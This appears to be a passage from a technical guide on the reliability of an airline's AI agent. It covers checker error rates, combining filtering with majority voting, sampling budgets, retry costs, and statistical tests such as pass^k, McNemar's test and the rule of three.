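The checker accepted 99 of about 484 wrong outputs, so α is about 20%. It rejected 55 of about 1,116 correct ones, so β is about 5%. Without the scaling in the last two columns, the 400 labels would give 9% for α and 12% for β, because rejected outputs make up half of the labels but only about a quarter of the log.

A checker is hard to judge from labelled correct outputs alone. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) measured model checkers in four settings. The checkers accepted 94% to 97% of correct outputs in every setting, but the share of wrong outputs they rejected ranged from 69% on maths problems to 4% on software repairs.

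The labelled sample should also include outputs that passed only after several rejections. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined accepted answers to maths problems and found that the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts a problem needed. LLM judges given the same job underestimated the checker's errors, so the airline shouldn't replace the human labels with a model's.

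### Combining the parts

Suppose the pilot finds the values used in earlier sections. Half the requests have θ = 0.95 and half have θ = 0.45, each request has two possible answers, α is 0.2 and β is 0.05. The table compares four systems, first when every wrong output has a 20% chance of passing, and then when wrong outputs always pass on a fifth of the requests and never pass on the rest. Both versions have the same average α. The harness redraws until it has enough accepted outputs.

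| System | Accuracy, random false acceptance | pass^5 | Accuracy, fixed blind spots | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Nine votes | 69% | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| Filter only | 89% | 63% | 94% | 88% |
| Filter, then nine votes | 99% | 95% | 93% | 90% |

When false acceptances are random, filtering and voting work much better together than separately. On a hard request where 45% of samples are correct, nine votes alone usually pick the wrong answer. Filtering first raises that share to 80%, which makes the correct answer the more common one, and nine votes then pick it 98% of the time.

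With fixed blind spots, the filter rejects every wrong output on four fifths of the requests. On the other fifth, it rejects no wrong outputs and a few correct ones. For the hard requests in that fifth, this lowers the correct share from 45% to 44%, and voting over nine outputs gives the right answer 35% of the time. These hard requests make up a tenth of the total and cause nearly all the errors. Adding votes lowers overall accuracy, which would fall to 90% with unlimited votes.

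A deterministic checker behaves more like the version with blind spots, because it gives the same call the same verdict every time, and an agent's wrong samples often propose the same call. False acceptances would be close to random only if the wrong samples were all different and the checker caught most kinds of error. Using a panel of models doesn't remove the problem. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems that eight LLM judges had rated, and found that a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the judges.

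Staff can distinguish the two patterns in the pilot by labeling several wrong outputs for the same request. When α is 0.2, the checker accepts both outputs in a random pair of wrong outputs 4% of the time if false acceptance is random, and 20% of the time if the checker has fixed blind spots.

The difference could determine whether the airline should use the agent. In the earlier example, a correct action saves $5 and a wrong one costs $200. At those values, filtering followed by nine votes gains about $2.80 per request when false acceptance is random, but loses about $8.40 when there are blind spots. Neither figure includes the cost of computation.

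### Choosing how many samples to draw

Iyengar turned this kind of calculation into a planner called SPLIT. It uses a labelled pilot to predict the success rate of each combination of models, samples and checks that fits the budget, then picks the best. He tested it on tasks outside the pilot, using published outputs from maths, science and coding benchmarks. In each setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, fell 2.5 points or more short of that choice in at least one setting.

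The planner chose well even when its forecasts were off. On competition programming problems, its largest forecast error across combinations averaged 3 to 8 points, but its choices lost only 0.2 to 1.2 points. Most of the forecasting error was common to all the combinations, so it didn't change their ranking. Ignoring correlation did more damage, increasing the planner's losses by a factor of 1.2 to 4.8 when Iyengar had it assume independent errors.

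Differences in the checker's accuracy between tasks also matter. On software tasks, a version of SPLIT that used one average set of error rates lost 2.4 points because the averages made the checker too strict. A version that let the error rates vary by task lost 0.3 points.

A strict checker can be a poor choice when the budget allows only one sample. In the same software tasks, a single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time without a filter but only 25.1% with a model filtering it, because the filter rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt. SPLIT used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. However, Iyengar counts an abstention as a failure. An airline that loses far more from a wrong cancellation than from a handover should filter even a single sample.

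The useful figure for redrawing after a failure is the cost of each *additional* success. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) calculated it from the recorded costs of a coding agent that used GPT-5 on 500 software tasks and restarted from the original prompt after each failure.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Cost of each completion added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 |
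| 2 | 66.1% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $10.14 |

With four attempts, the average cost per completion was $1.32, but the last few completions cost more than that. If a completed task is worth $5, the service should allow two attempts and hand over the tasks that are still unfinished. Huang proves that the cost of each additional completion can't fall from one attempt to the next if each task's success rate and the price of an attempt stay fixed, since easy tasks tend to succeed early, leaving harder ones for later attempts. On airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, four attempts raised the average cost per completion by about 24%.

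Huang's calculation stops sampling when the benchmark's grader reports success, but an airline doesn't have that grader when a real customer writes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a retry experiment use only a failure signal that the deployed system will have. In its experiment, the airline should therefore stop at the first output its own checker accepts and count how many accepted outputs are wrong.

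A good check is usually a better use of money than many more votes. *Odds Law* gives the example of a model that is right 55% of the time and a checker that accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. Sampling until the checker accepts an output raises accuracy to 83% and takes 1.9 samples on average. A vote would need about 90 samples to reach the same accuracy.

 

Repeating a model's check can even do harm. If a majority of k judges accepts a wrong output with probability F_k and a correct one with probability T_k, Iyengar shows that going from one judge to k lowers the highest accuracy that filtering can reach when

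F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

With nine judge calls instead of one, the system accepted 5% more wrong answers and 3% more correct answers on a set of maths problems, and its success rate hardly changed. On hard science questions, it accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and its success rate rose by 1.2 points with four samples and 4.8 points with 64.

### Spending the budget where mistakes are permanent

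The airline's agent can repeat a failed lookup, but it may not be able to restore a cancelled seat. Extra samples should therefore go first to decisions the airline can't undo. Sampling selected steps is also much cheaper than repeating whole runs. According to *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), sampling n whole runs costs n times as much as one, while extra samples at selected steps add only the cost of their own output and a discounted charge for text the model has already processed.

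Suppose a run has ten equal steps, each step's input costs as much as its output, and the discounted input rate is a tenth of the normal one. Drawing nine samples at the one step that cancels a booking adds 44% to the cost of the run. Drawing nine whole runs adds 800%. Neither figure includes the cost of the checker.

If the airline can't check every decision, it can rank them by how much a check would help. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, when every check uses the same amount of the budget and the harness can use only the vote margin, the best policy starts with the margins where a check reduces errors most, which aren't always the narrowest, and stops when the expected gain reaches zero. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt banking, law and consulting tasks ten times each, and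 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

Their system uses the same model to check both kinds of claim against the source files. Across five benchmarks, choosing an attempt this way scored 4.1 points higher than a single attempt with Opus and 4.4 points higher with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Voting gained less. A verifier with the same files and tools but no set procedure gained about half as much as their system. For the airline, these results support checking every irreversible action against the database, even after a unanimous vote.

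Delay matters because the customer is waiting. Collecting nine accepted outputs takes about 10 draws on an easy request and 17 on a hard one. At five seconds each, 17 draws in sequence would take almost a minute and a half, but the harness can send most of them at once. Making only nine draws, all in parallel, and voting among those that pass would still give the right answer about 96% of the time if false acceptance is random. The harness can also stop at the first accepted output, which in Iyengar's tests gave almost the same success rate as using the full budget and cost 5% to 25% less.

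### Testing the finished system

The airline should decide what results it requires before it runs the test, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. It should also keep the measures separate, because a high completion rate could otherwise hide a few expensive cancellations. It should test on requests it didn't use to tune the rules or choose the number of samples.

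The main measure is the pass^k of the whole system, which can be far below its pass@k even with recent models. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 operations research tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 all three times.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If a request succeeds in seven of eight runs, this shortcut gives a pass^5 of 51%, while the estimator based on groups of five runs gives 38%.

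Repeating the same request doesn't test everything that changes in service. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with reworded requests, tool faults and changed data formats. Across 24 months of model releases, reliability improved less than accuracy. Most models handled the faults and formats well, but some did much worse when the request was reworded. The airline's test should therefore include rewordings such as "drop Tuesday, Friday stays".

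A system that draws 13 samples per decision should also be compared with a stronger model that costs as much for one sample. This cost must include rejected draws, checker calls and retries, and both systems should have the same final check before they act. Iyengar's results show that either can win. On competition programming problems, SPLIT and always using the strongest model had statistically indistinguishable results. On maths problems with a simulated checker, always using the strongest model scored about 12 points lower on average, mainly because the smallest budgets didn't cover even one sample from that model. A higher price doesn't guarantee a better result. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the most expensive run was among the best available for its cost on only one of nine benchmarks.

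Next, the airline should rerun the same requests with one part removed at a time. In the calculation with random false acceptance, removing the filter lowers accuracy from 99% to 69%, and removing the vote lowers it to 89%. These losses add up to 40 percentage points, more than the system's total gain of 29, because each part depends on the other. In the calculation with blind spots, removing the vote raises accuracy slightly and saves most of the computation.

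Because both versions handle the same requests, the airline can ignore those where they get the same result. Suppose each version runs every request once, and removing a rule breaks 14 requests and fixes 3. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, gives

(|14 − 3| − 1)² / (14 + 3) = 5.9.

This is above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the airline runs each request several times, it should compare success counts request by request, for instance with the Wilcoxon test used in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026).

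### How much a clean test proves

If a system fails with probability p on each of S independent runs, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^S. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the *rule of three*: if no failures occur, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/S, with 95% confidence. For 300 runs with no failures, the limit is about 1%. With one failure, it rises to about 1.6%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses the rule of three to plan its tests of network agents, because the normal approximation doesn't work when the failure rate is near zero.

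The runs have to be independent, which repeats of the same requests are not. Thirty requests run ten times each also make 300 runs, but at ρ = 0.3 the effective number is

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 81,

and the limit is 3/81, or about 4%. To get back to 1% with ten runs of each request, the airline would need 111 requests and 1,110 runs without a failure. With one run each, 300 requests would be enough.

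A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, and the value for single samples may be too low for the finished system. In the calculation with blind spots, filtering and voting remove most of the scattered errors but leave the repeated ones, so ρ rises from 0.30 to 0.63. The same 300 clean runs then only put an upper bound of between 6% and 7% on the failure rate.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrected a result for this reason. Its experiment recorded no target events in 141 trials, and early drafts gave an upper limit of 2.7% on their rate. But the trials came from only nine configurations, some with 30 trials and others with one. Allowing for this grouping, the limit was 8.8% at ρ = 0.1 and 16.6% at ρ = 0.25.

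A limit on the average failure rate also gives a minimum for pass^k. If the failure rate is at most 1%, pass^5 is at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that differences between requests can only raise pass^5 above this minimum. When requests do differ, though, the failures recur on the same kinds of request.
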